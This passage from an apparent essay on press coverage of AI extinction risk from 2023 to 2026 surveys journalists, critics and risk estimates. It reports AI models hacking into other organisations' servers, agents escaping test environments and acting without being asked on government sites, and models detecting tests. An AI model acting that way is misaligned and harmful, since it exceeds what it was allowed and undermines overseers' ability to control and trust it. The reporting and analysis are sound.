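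Ian Hogarth's article "We must slow down the race to God-like AI" appeared in the *Financial Times* in mid-April and was widely read. Hogarth invested in AI companies, so readers could not easily dismiss him as an outsider who disliked technology. Most of the passages that Nerlich quotes are about alignment, the work of giving an AI system goals that match human values. Hogarth wrote that Shane Legg, who had spoken at the 2010 Singularity Summit, now led this work at DeepMind. Researchers had trained GPT-4 to refuse questions about how to self-harm, which an earlier version without that training had answered. Hogarth called alignment an essentially unsolved research problem, as Yudkowsky had concluded by about 2003. Nerlich says that before she began writing about the subject that June, she had heard of alignment only "in the context of car tyres".

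The British government soon put Hogarth in charge of a new AI safety taskforce, so reporters could quote him as an official as well.

Geoffrey Hinton probably did more than anyone else that spring to give reporters the recognised source they had lacked. On May 1 *The New York Times* reported that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. In 2015 he had been one of the experts who reassured readers of *The New Yorker* that superintelligent machines were decades away. He now told Cade Metz of the *Times* that he used to think they were 30 to 50 years off or even further, but no longer did. In 2009 leading AI researchers would have told a reporter that they discounted Yudkowsky's claims, but in May 2023 one of the most honoured of them was making similar claims himself. The range of views in the news widened as soon as the acknowledged experts disagreed in public, as Bennett's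 indexing hypothesis would predict.

Politicians were still getting used to the idea. When Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee on May 16, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted his earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Scott Alexander had invented almost the same exchange in 2014, with a fictional reporter who changed the subject from nuclear war to unemployment in bombed factories.

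On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement asking the world to take possible extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement was 22 words long because the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat was or how to stop it, according to *Q&A* (2023), a *Columbia Journalism Review* interview with John Mecklin, editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told *The New York Times* that a list of 30 possible remedies would have diluted the message. Yudkowsky's arguments had always been hard to quote, but reporters could print this whole statement with the names of its signatories and explain its importance in a paragraph.

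*Time* then put "The End of Humanity" on the cover of its June 12 issue, with a line about how real the risk was. Twelve years earlier, it had introduced readers to the singularity through Kurzweil's hope of living forever.

In 2020 the *Bulletin*, founded in 1945 by veterans of the atomic bomb project, had treated AI mainly as something that could worsen nuclear war and climate change. In June 2023 CJR suggested that all journalists might have to get used to covering AI as an existential question, because experts were debating it as one. CJR also quoted a sceptic, the linguist Emily Bender, who thought AI companies were pointing at a monster to distract people from what the companies were doing. In Britain, *The Independent* quoted Martin Rees saying that AI was a threat on the scale of a pandemic but would not kill off humanity. A few days later many newspapers reported a warning from an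 adviser to Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, that AI could be powerful enough to kill many people within two years.

### A quieter year and a half

Sunak held his AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that mentioned possible "catastrophic" harm. Two weeks later OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, then took him back within five days. News outlets covered the events heavily, and many reporters wondered whether a dispute about safety had caused the dismissal, but the board had said only that he was not consistently candid.

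After that the press paid less attention to extinction. The evidence for this is indirect, because nobody has published a count that shows it and coverage of AI in general kept growing. In May 2024 Max Tegmark, whose institute had organised the pause letter, complained to *The Guardian* that big technology companies had distracted the world from existential risk. The next big summit after Seoul, held in Paris in February 2025, dropped "safety" from its name, and Vice President JD Vance told the audience that he had come to talk about opportunity instead of safety.

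The most likely reason is that reporters had no new events to tie the warnings to. Hinton had already left Google, and a second statement with the same signatures would have been a much smaller story than the first. The six months that the pause letter asked for passed without a pause or a disaster. Meanwhile, elections, copyright lawsuits and Nvidia's share price gave AI reporters plenty of other things to write about.

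Experts who warned about AI kept their standing in this period, and Hinton's rose. He shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in October 2024, and told the committee by phone that he worried about AI systems getting out of control. Company insiders were also speaking up. In June 2024 Roose interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI and put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%. The article was prominent but did not lead to widespread coverage. Two years later a much less alarming estimate from another departing researcher was reported around the world, so the number itself can't explain the difference in coverage.

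### Nearer dates, 2025

The next rise in attention began with columnists rather than an event. On March 4, 2025, Ezra Klein of *The New York Times* published a conversation with Ben Buchanan, President Biden's former AI adviser. According to CJR's *Q&A* (2025) with the critic Max Read, Klein said that people from laboratories and government kept telling him that AGI was "really about to happen", and that they expected it in two to three years. Ten days later Roose wrote that what was happening in AI was "bigger than most people understand". Casey Newton, who co-hosts a podcast with Roose, had already argued that sceptics were underestimating the technology, and Joshua Rothman of *The New Yorker* soon urged people outside the industry to join the discussion about AGI.

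None of these columns was prompted by a film, an open letter or a resignation. Klein wrote his only because his sources had changed their minds about when AGI would arrive, and it is unusual for a newspaper to trust a forecast that much. John Markoff's sources in 2009 were scientists who mostly discounted superintelligence, while Klein heard about AGI from officials who had worked on government policy for it. His sources' dates fall between March 2027 and March 2028, so it is too early to tell whether they were right.

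Read, who objected to all this, hoped that journalists would leave the concept of AGI "in the rearview mirror". He also mentioned one reason they couldn't, which was that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft let OpenAI end the partnership if its board declared that the company had achieved AGI. Once billions of dollars depended on the definition of AGI, business reporters had reason to cover it whether or not they believed in it. "Superintelligence" also became business news that summer, when Meta named a new division Superintelligence Labs and newspapers reported that it was offering some researchers more than $100 million to join.

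On April 3 Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which a fictional company automates its own AI research during 2027. In one of its two endings, the resulting AI kills everyone. One of the co-authors was Scott Alexander, whose readers had once urged people not to talk to *The New York Times*. Roose covered the forecast in that newspaper the same day. He also asked Ali Farhadi, head of the Allen Institute for AI, who said it did not seem to be based on scientific evidence. Farhadi had succeeded Oren Etzioni, whose 2016 poll was supposed to show that experts did not fear superintelligence. Reporters still consulted recognised experts, but an expert's doubts no longer kept a forecast out of the news. In May Vance told Ross Douthat, another *Times* columnist, that he had read *AI 2027*.

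A forecast with dates is easier to cover than Good's argument because readers can picture each step, and editors can return to the forecast when one of its months arrives. Critics can also easily attack it if a month passes without the predicted event.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, came out on September 16, 2025, and became a bestseller. The book argued that companies grow AI systems through training instead of designing them, can't choose what the systems will want, and would therefore lose control of anything much cleverer than themselves. Its publication gave newspapers an ordinary reason to cover the subject, as Bostrom's book had in 2014, but Yudkowsky's standing in the press had changed. A *Scientific American* blogger had once introduced him as a holder of preposterous beliefs. Now Roose profiled him at length in the *New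 York Times* a few days before publication, although the newspaper's own reviewer disliked the book. In October, a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agreed that it could be safe and the public wanted it drew signatures from a group too varied to ridicule easily, including Hinton, Bengio, the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex.

Coverage in 2025 was mixed. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August, disappointed many users, and for much of the autumn business reporters were more interested in whether AI investment was a bubble.

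### Break-ins, summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI called the break-in a "significant security incident". *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, an Associated Press (AP) explainer (Veiga, 2026), identifies one of the models as the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and describes another as a more capable model that OpenAI was still testing. Within days Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during tests. Meta reported a similar case in early August.

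Some observers noted that people had switched off some of the safeguards in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, and none of the models needed to be an AGI. Still, these were the first widely reported events that resembled what Vinge and Yudkowsky had warned about, software escaping from where its makers had put it. Until then, readers knew of such escapes only from fiction. A break-in also gave reporters a victim to call and a company that had to answer questions, which they had never had when covering superintelligence.

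The companies made these disclosures themselves and had an obvious interest in how people understood them. But a company gains little by admitting that its product attacked a neighbour, so reporters had more reason to believe these statements than the average forecast.

### Jacob Coxon and the September wave

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, an interview for the news site Axios, reported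 over 115 million views, which is the safer description because one person can account for several views.

Coxon was not an obvious person for editors to trust. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, while other researchers had resigned over safety after much longer careers. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared it would, because people under pressure to race have to cut corners. The best evidence of his sincerity was that he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, although he still owned some in OpenAI. Veiga reported that Coxon put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at 10%. Kokotajlo's figure in 2024, for a somewhat broader range of outcomes, was 70%.

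In 2005 a reporter would have phoned a senior scientist to ask whether a young researcher like Coxon was right, and would probably have dropped the story after the call. In 2026 a senior scientist at Coxon's own company backed him before reporters had to ask. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported within a day that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. That Saturday, within five days of Coxon's claim, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the industry needed to slow down. He warned that without more safeguards, AI agents working together might be able to seize control of the internet within six to twelve months.

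The July break-ins probably explain most of the difference between the reactions to Kokotajlo and Coxon. AP's story on Coxon's resignation mentions them around the fourth paragraph, as events readers may remember, and Coxon cited them when Mills asked him about the danger. He also told her that models now detect when people are testing them, which he said had once been science fiction but was now "just a daily fact" of the work. Senator Bernie Sanders soon said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, and Volker Türk, the United Nations human rights chief, asked countries for "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety.

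By the following Monday the subject was widely covered. The French news agency AFP asked on September 11 whether AI could really kill us all (*Doomsday tech*, 2026). On September 14 the Society of Environmental Journalists, whose members mostly cover pollution and climate, listed an article on the subject for them (SEJ, *AI Could Possibly End Humanity. How Are Humans Supposed to Process That?*, 2026). The coverage was large enough that critics in two languages objected to it within about a week. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, linked to reports by *The Wall Street Journal*, the BBC and NBC and condemned them. Lennard (2026) objected in The Intercept, in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. The French media critic Thibault Prévost described the week as one more media panic in *L'IA va tous nous tuer* ("AI is going to kill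 us all").

Veiga's explainer, published that Monday, is a good example of what ordinary readers now got. A news agency produced it, so local papers and websites could run it without a reporter who understood the subject. Veiga explains what AGI means and warns that the definition is loose. He separates disasters that a machine might cause from those that people might cause with one, and traces the worry back to Alan Turing in 1951. He asks how reasonable the fears are and answers, "No one knows." He adds that, according to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, current systems are not capable enough to cause a loss of control. In 2012, stories about the same question had run under pictures of the Terminator. Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, a media column in *The Irish Times*, still found the coverage short on answers.

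### OpenAI's pause

The story might have faded within a month, as Bill Joy's did, but on Friday, September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways over the summer while searching American government websites. Hours later it said it had paused training of its latest models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported for AP that this was the company's second halt in three months.

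The incidents were minor. On the Department of Education's site, agents found developer keys, which give programs access to data, but collected only public information. In the other case, agents took freely available material from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being asked. Transluce, a testing group, said agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack the Education Department. OpenAI did not confirm this.

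OpenAI's later account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), puts the pause between September 20 and October 1 and gives a different cause, a research model that had gained limited internet access. Reporters had little means of checking either account. They now had a steady supply of events to cover, but most of what they knew about them came from the companies involved.

Nobody had paused when a thousand eminent people asked for a pause in 2023. A laboratory had now paused for its own reasons, and said that it expected to do so again. President Trump, who had agreed with Xi Jinping that week to share information on AI dangers, told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

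### "Super Intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), its purpose was to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported that federal agencies were to use "Super Intelligence", or "SI", in official documents and communications. The order did not change the legal definition of AI, but Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026) noted that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new one.

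The same day, after a meeting at the White House, technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

Specialists had used the word "superintelligence" only for machines that nobody had yet built. The American government now uses almost the same word for all AI products, including spam filters. People in Washington can say it without risking embarrassment, because it no longer commits them to a belief about the future. This broader usage also makes the original idea harder to discuss. For example, Sanders had promised a bill to ban superintelligence, which in the new official vocabulary would mean banning every AI product in the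 country.

Most of the press did not adopt the term at first. Compton, Robles and Stanciuc all put it in quotation marks in their headlines, and Stanciuc's page is titled "First a gulf, then a lake, now a technology", a reference to Trump's renaming of the Gulf of Mexico. In November the government-funded Voice of America used "SI" without explanation in a headline about human control of weapons. Reuters still used "AI" in its headlines in December.

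### October to December

Roose's *The AGI Chronicles*, a history of the race to build superintelligence, came out during this period. On October 1, CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI* opened by saying that the world was "awakening" to the threats of AI amid many reports of agents defying their makers. Eight days later, *In 'The AGI Chronicles,' Kevin Roose details the feuds* (2026), from Here & Now, a programme NPR produces with a Boston station, began by saying that "the world seems to be waking up" to warnings that rogue AI could kill everyone on Earth. The writer dated this to "the past month or so".

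The extinction statement, *Time*'s June 2023 cover and the Bletchley summit had apparently left so little impression that a broadcaster could present the warnings as new. By November 8, coverage was again tracing the subject further back. NPR's *Kevin Roose on the quasi-religious pursuit of artificial general intelligence* (2026) told listeners that billionaire executives had been fighting about the possibility for a decade or more. That period covers Musk and Altman but leaves out the people who argued about artificial general intelligence on mailing lists in the 1990s.

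In the following weeks, governments produced much of the news. Reuters reported on December 3, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The next day it carried a Bloomberg report that the European Commission was planning formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Reporters can follow an audit deadline or an investigation for months, even when no researcher resigns and no chatbot behaves oddly. Coverage of stem-cell research had grown in the same way once politicians argued about it.

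### Three waves compared

| Wave | What readers could already see | Best-known sources | What governments did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | Chatbots that wrote fluently | Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three laboratories | A summit and a declaration |
| 2025 | Better chatbots, and very large investments | Columnists, former OpenAI staff, Yudkowsky and Soares | Very little about superintelligence |
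| September 2026 | AI agents that had broken into other organisations | Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei | A voluntary accord, an order on terminology and planned investigations |

News pegs have kept appearing. They became scarcer in 2024 only for stories about extinction, while AI companies went on releasing products. Since July 2026 they have included break-ins, pauses and audits that bear directly on whether people can control these systems. As long as the companies keep releasing models, editors are unlikely to face another year like 2005, when almost no week brought anything to report on the subject.

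The most durable change is probably that reporters now have recognised sources. Since May 2023 they have been able to quote several distinguished scientists who say that AI could end in disaster, and Hinton's Nobel Prize made it easier to choose one during the quietest stretch of coverage. They can also quote distinguished scientists who disagree. Unlike Good and Vinge, most of the newer sources work for AI companies or have recently left them, which is a weakness. AP noted in September that both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, and that sceptics regarded talk of danger as a way of making a product look powerful.

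Newsrooms now also have reporters who cover the subject year after year. Roose wrote about the Bing chatbot in 2023, about Kokotajlo in 2024, and about AGI, *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky in 2025. He published his book in 2026. Nobody at a general newspaper followed superintelligence that closely in the 2000s. The disadvantage is that one columnist's judgement now affects a good deal of what Americans read about the subject.

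Ridicule of the subject has declined but not disappeared. President Biden's press secretary laughed at a question about it in March 2023, and by September 2026 President Trump was discussing AI dangers with Xi Jinping. But even Coxon told Mills that "the word doom is kind of silly", and most jokes about the subject in September 2026 were about Trump's choice of name.

High levels of attention have not lasted so far. Interest in extinction dropped within a year of the 2023 wave, and by early December 2026 only about three months had passed since Coxon's resignation, too little time to tell whether the attention that followed would last. Coverage in spring 2023 doesn't quite count as sustained, because nearly all of it responded to ChatGPT or to an open letter. Coverage in spring 2025 comes closer, because Klein, Roose, Newton and Rothman all decided within a few months that AGI was worth their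 readers' time, without any new disaster or product to prompt them.

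## Whether the delay was a failure of journalism

At the end of 2024, a few months before Ezra Klein and Kevin Roose told *New York Times* readers that AGI might be close, Shakeel Hashim, in *The media reckons with AGI*, accused most journalists of scoffing at the idea. Hashim edited Transformer, a newsletter about AI, and ran the grants programme at the Tarbell Center, so he had a professional interest in more coverage. His argument has three premises:

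1. Climate coverage came too late and did harm. The NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate in 1988 that man-made warming was real and potentially catastrophic. For decades afterwards journalists presented the question as a dispute between two sides, and the public and politicians took it less seriously than they should have.
2. AGI may be near. Many people at AI companies sincerely expected it within two years, and independent scientists such as Hinton and Bengio also thought it was coming. They could be wrong, as earlier forecasters were, but AI was improving fast enough that they might be right.
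3. AGI would change work, science, war and politics, so the public should have a say. In 2024 almost everyone who was seriously thinking about it worked for a company that was trying to build it.

He concluded that reporters should stop presenting AGI as a marketing stunt, cover AI much more, and investigate how the police and military would use it and whether governments were doing enough to prevent a catastrophe.

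Hashim's argument doesn't require reporters to believe that AGI is coming. Its second premise is only that AGI may be near, so a list of failed forecasts can't refute it. But the same premise limits how far back the criticism applies. In 1995 or 2005 nobody had good evidence that AGI was close, and an editor who ignored it wasn't keeping readers out of an urgent decision. At most, the argument shows that newspapers were several years late, far less than the 57 years since Good's paper.

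### The comparison with climate change

*The New York Times* put Hansen's testimony on its front page the next day. Hashim's complaint is about the coverage that followed, and good evidence supports it. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff sampled 636 articles on global warming that four large American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. In 53% of them, reporters gave roughly as much attention to the view that the warming was natural as to the view that people were contributing to it.

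Articles that presented climate scientists as evenly split misled readers because those scientists largely agreed. Scientists had no such agreement about AGI for reporters to misrepresent, though in 2009 the leading ones mostly discounted superintelligence. A reporter who followed the lesson of climate coverage and deferred to them would have reported that view, as John Markoff did.

Hashim also makes 1988 sound more settled than it was. Climate scientists had agreed for years that more carbon dioxide would warm the planet, but many thought Hansen was too quick to announce that the warming had already begun. The United Nations climate panel did not report a "discernible human influence" until 1995. The comparison still partly holds, because Hansen's warning deserved coverage before all his colleagues had accepted it. In 2023 CJR similarly treated experts' disagreement about AI as a reason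 to cover the question. By then Hinton and Bengio were on one side of that disagreement, whereas in 2005 a reporter would have struggled to find two scientists of their rank who disagreed.

Hansen also had better evidence to show an editor. He could point to a century of thermometer readings and to nineteenth-century physics. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had an argument, and Kurzweil had graphs of computer speeds.

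Hashim writes that the failure "undoubtedly" led people to take climate change less seriously, but he doesn't show how much of the inaction newspapers caused. Governments had other reasons to put off making fuel expensive.

Oil companies paid people to cast doubt on climate science, so reporters who distrusted the companies were more likely to get the science right. The heads of AI companies, by contrast, have signed warnings about their own products, so the same distrust now gives reporters a reason to doubt the warnings. Most critics of recent AI coverage start from this distrust.

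### Read and Heaven on the word "AGI"

In his 2025 interview with CJR, Max Read denied that journalists were underestimating AI. He saw some who doubted the technology, some who doubted anyone would make money from it, and others excited about both. He thought columnists like Roose might be mistaking hostile replies on social media for the opinion of the press. Hashim and Read may both have been right, because Hashim was describing the eye-rolling he met among ordinary reporters and Read was describing the best-known columnists.

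Read objected mainly to the term "AGI". He said it has no widely accepted, measurable definition, and that people picture it as the moment when Dr Frankenstein throws the switch. He expected AI to spread gradually through business and politics, with no day on which everyone agrees that AGI has arrived. He preferred to compare language models to the printing press, as a new way to store and retrieve human knowledge. He argued that reporters could drop "AGI" without pretending that AI doesn't work. He also wanted a believer to explain why anyone should trust the promises about AI when similar promises about cryptocurrency had failed.

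That last request is fair, and by late 2026 it had a good answer. In July 2025, three months after the interview, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reached the gold-medal score on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, by solving five of its six problems. A year later, AI agents were breaking into other organisations' computers. A printing press can do neither, so Read's comparison is less convincing now than it was at the time of the interview.

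His doubts about a single threshold have held up much better. The agents behind the break-ins didn't need to be AGI, and a reporter who asked only whether AGI had arrived would have had no reason to write about them. Reporters would do better to ask which jobs a system can do without help and how often it gets them wrong.

The two-year period in the forecast that Hashim reported in December 2024 is almost over. Whether the forecast has come true depends on which definition of AGI his sources meant, which supports Read's argument.

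Will Douglas Heaven of *MIT Technology Review*, who had reported on AI for more than a decade, went further than Read. In an October 2025 essay quoted in Mind Matters' *At tech mag*, he called AGI "a lot like a conspiracy theory", and perhaps the most consequential one of our time. He argued that belief in AGI was supporting the value of some of the world's biggest companies and justifying new power plants and data centres. He was sure that intelligence isn't a commodity, and he thought the belief depended on treating it as one that companies can get more of with the right data, computing power or neural network.

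Heaven was right that a lot of money depended on the forecast. The comparison with conspiracy theories is weaker. People who believe in a secret plot can explain away a lack of evidence as part of the plot. AI companies announce what they are trying to build, and outsiders test the results, so the public can see if their forecasts fail. Heaven also set aside whether AI would keep improving, and it did improve over the following year.

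### Who is warning, and who pays them

Nirit Weiss-Blatt accepts that newspapers may report warnings about AI, but wants them to identify the people behind the warnings. In Freethink, she complains that reporters rarely mention the rationalists and effective altruists, or the wealthy donors who paid for hundreds of organisations devoted to existential risk from AI. She names Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, who is now in prison for fraud. She thinks readers should be told that the Future of Life Institute received more than half a billion dollars from a cryptocurrency donation in 2021 when it lobbies in Washington. She suggests that reporters ask who is giving each warning, what ideas shaped it, and who pays for that person's work. She also advises them to report outcomes between utopia and apocalypse, avoid writing about AI as if it were a person, and quote balanced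 people instead of the loudest ones.

Newspapers could easily adopt all of this, and disclosing funding seems plainly right. But her three questions are all about the speaker. She calls the scenarios "riddled with holes" without identifying the holes, so a reporter would still have to find them. Research can also be worth reading when its funder has a stake in the subject, as with the crash tests that American car insurers pay for because fewer crashes save them money. Nor does donor funding easily explain the warnings from Hinton, who had a long career and a well-paid job at Google before he said anything alarming.

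Émile Torres, who belonged to the movement from 2009 to 2019, wants reporters to study the beliefs of those giving the warnings even more closely. *The Media Is Failing Us* (Torres, 2026) lists seven questions that journalists should be able to answer before they cover the race to build superintelligence. The first is about "TESCREAL", an acronym for seven overlapping sets of ideas, including transhumanism, Extropianism, rationalism and effective altruism. Torres says their followers share a hope that people will create or become a new species and spread through the universe, with trillions of digital minds living in simulated worlds.

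Readers who see "existential risk" in a newspaper will assume it means that everyone dies. Torres points out that Bostrom introduced the term in 2002 for a wider class of events, including any that would stop humanity from reaching that posthuman future. Torres thinks that a superintelligence built to bring about such a future would probably also end the human species. Torres's complaint is that reporters leave out this second danger and rely on sources who would welcome that outcome, not that they exaggerate the risk.

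Jeff Jarvis, a longtime critic of the American press, uses the same acronym but draws a different conclusion. In his essay *They're Covering the Wrong AI Story*, which Stephen Downes (2026) quotes in a piece of the same title, Jarvis complains that the press treats the heads of AI companies "as experts and even intellectuals". Downes thought the essay was crude and much too long, but "not wrong". In November, in *A glossary for AI cultists vs. us*, Jarvis (2026) attacked *Politico* for using "AI doomers" in a headline about the winners of the American midterm elections. He thinks the doomers are the people who say their own technology could kill everyone and want unrestricted control of it for that reason. This describes some executives but not Yudkowsky, who wants governments to ban the technology.

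These critics can't all be right about motives. If AI executives invented the danger to sell a product, they don't believe in it. But Torres argues that the founders were sincere, that they started their companies to bring about a posthuman future, and that profit became important only after ChatGPT. Weiss-Blatt quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, boasting that its ideas had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. That supports Torres, and it means reporters who dismissed those ideas as marketing missed a large part of the story.

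Reporters have long described the believers. In 1995, Jim McClellan introduced readers of *The Observer* to the Extropians and their hopes of immortality. Newspapers lacked a careful assessment of whether the claims about machines were true, and more profiles of the people who made them would not have provided one.

### The complaints about September 2026

Critics found their strongest examples in the flood of stories after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic. The BBC programme *Newsnight* asked Hinton about the view of Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, that the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years was above 10%. Hinton called this "not unreasonable", and the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied, "Wow. Oh my god." In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an essay for the British magazine *Prospect*, Ball cites this exchange as an example of how little anyone questioned where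 the number came from. He writes that reporters assumed the people who make the technology must know best. An earlier article, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026), argued that working in the industry makes people less reliable as commentators, and that most of their predictions have been wrong.

In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) also complains that journalists repeated figures of 10%, 20% and 30% without asking for evidence. The article adds some failed predictions from elsewhere in the technology business. Bill Gates said in 2004 that spam would be gone in two years, and Elon Musk said about fifteen years ago that someone would walk on Mars within ten.

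They have a good case about the interviews. A presenter's astonishment doesn't help anyone judge a probability, and Derbyshire could have asked Hinton how he would arrive at such a figure. Some news coverage was better, including the Associated Press's, which told readers that no one knew how reasonable the fears were. But Jones also lists loss of control among the alarms that have never come true, and some loss of control had already happened by October 2026, when the article appeared. OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' computers, though nobody died.

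Karl Bode, an American technology writer, was angrier. In his first article on the subject, he wrote that there was no evidence of software about to gain "full human-level awareness" and kill everyone. Coxon had warned about superintelligence that improves itself, which is a different claim. A machine doesn't need to be aware of anything to be dangerous, just as Bostrom's paperclip machine doesn't need to hate people. Bode accepted that criminals might use AI agents to build biological weapons or attack a power grid, and that the danger of automated hacking was real and growing, so he disagreed with the people he was mocking less than his headline suggests.

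Bode's second article, *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026), criticised *The New York Times* for presenting Coxon's resignation as a whistleblower's rebellion that would "change everything". He wrote on September 24 that nothing had changed and nobody was slowing down, but OpenAI announced a pause in training the next day. His criticism of what reporters left out was more convincing. He pointed out that the Trump administration had dismissed the people responsible for preparing American computer systems for attack, which would have been useful background for readers frightened by software that hacks. He also noted that none of the journalists asked Coxon how he had voted.

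Other critics thought the coverage helped the industry. Thibault Prévost subtitled his column on that week "anatomy of a journalistic failure" and wrote that the panic had delighted the industry. *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* (O'Connell, 2026) describes apocalyptic ideas as part of a hype cycle that helps AI companies attract investment. But AI shares fell that week, so investors did not obviously reward the warnings. Lennard mentions the fall in the same article that suggests the executives might profit from the fear.

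### Whether extinction stories distract people

Lennard argues more carefully that, whatever executives believe, talk of extinction is "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with the harm that AI already does. She found the timing suspicious because Americans of different parties were uniting against data centres and New York's schools had just restricted AI in classrooms.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, and registered their plans beforehand so they couldn't choose a convenient analysis afterwards. Participants read one of three kinds of headlines, about AI as a catastrophic threat, its present harms such as bias, or its benefits, and then said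 how worried they were about various risks.

People who read the catastrophic headlines worried more about catastrophe, but about as much as before about everything else. This suggests that fear of extinction doesn't distract people from present harms. In all the groups, people were much more concerned about present harms than about extinction.

This is good evidence about readers, but senators and editors could be distracted too. A senator has a limited number of hearings and an editor has a limited number of reporters, and a survey taken minutes after someone reads a headline would not show how either one uses them. For newspapers, the content analysis by Allaham and colleagues is reassuring, since existential risk came far behind societal risks such as job losses. The articles in the analysis stop in October 2024, so the balance may have been different in September 2026.

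The evidence is thinner for politicians, but the two concerns seem to have reinforced each other. According to the *Politico* article that annoyed Jarvis, "safety hawks, populists, and child-safety advocates" joined forces against AI companies in the November midterms. Jarvis agreed with that part. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* also combines the two, arguing that private companies should not have so much power over the future whether or not AI causes extinction.

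### How to report a 10% chance

In *A Failure, But Not of Prediction*, published on Slate Star Codex in April 2020, Scott Alexander looked back at the articles that had told readers in January and February not to panic about the coronavirus. He didn't blame reporters for failing to foresee the pandemic, since many experts had failed too, but he asked what odds the reporters would have given. If a reporter thought there was a 10% chance of disaster, "it probably won't happen" was accurate but terrible advice. Alexander suggested that the headline should have begun "TEN PERCENT CHANCE THAT THERE IS ABOUT TO BE A PANDEMIC".

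Yudkowsky had drawn a similar distinction in 2001, using the example of a toll bridge. To be cautious, someone forecasting the bridge's income should assume half the expected traffic, while the engineer designing it should assume ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. Reporters who called superintelligence unlikely thought they were being cautious, but they were applying the caution that suits an income forecast to a question about safety.

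Alexander's rule is harder to apply to AI. Epidemiologists in early 2020 had records of earlier outbreaks and a rising count of cases from Wuhan, but there is no record of any species building superintelligent machines. An estimate of the probability of extinction is one person's judgement, and the estimates in the news don't describe the same event.

| Who | Chance | Of what | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
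| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | Over 10% | AI wipes out humanity | Within ten years |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, 2024 | 70% | AI destroys or catastrophically harms humanity | No date given |
| Toby Ord, 2020 | 10% | Existential catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals | Within a century |
| Median researcher, 2016 survey | 5% | Extremely bad outcome, such as extinction | In the long run |

Headlines reporting Hubinger's and Ord's risk estimates would be almost the same. But if the risk is spread evenly over the period each estimate covers, Hubinger's comes to at least 1% a year and Ord's to about 0.1%.

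A fair report could fit into three sentences that a presenter could read out in half a minute. A researcher who works on AI safety at Anthropic thinks there is more than a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years. He has no past cases to calculate this from, and other researchers' estimates range from close to zero to well over half. Even a 1% chance would be far above the risk that people accept from an aeroplane or a nuclear power station, which is why some researchers want companies to slow down.

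### The article a newspaper could have run in 2005

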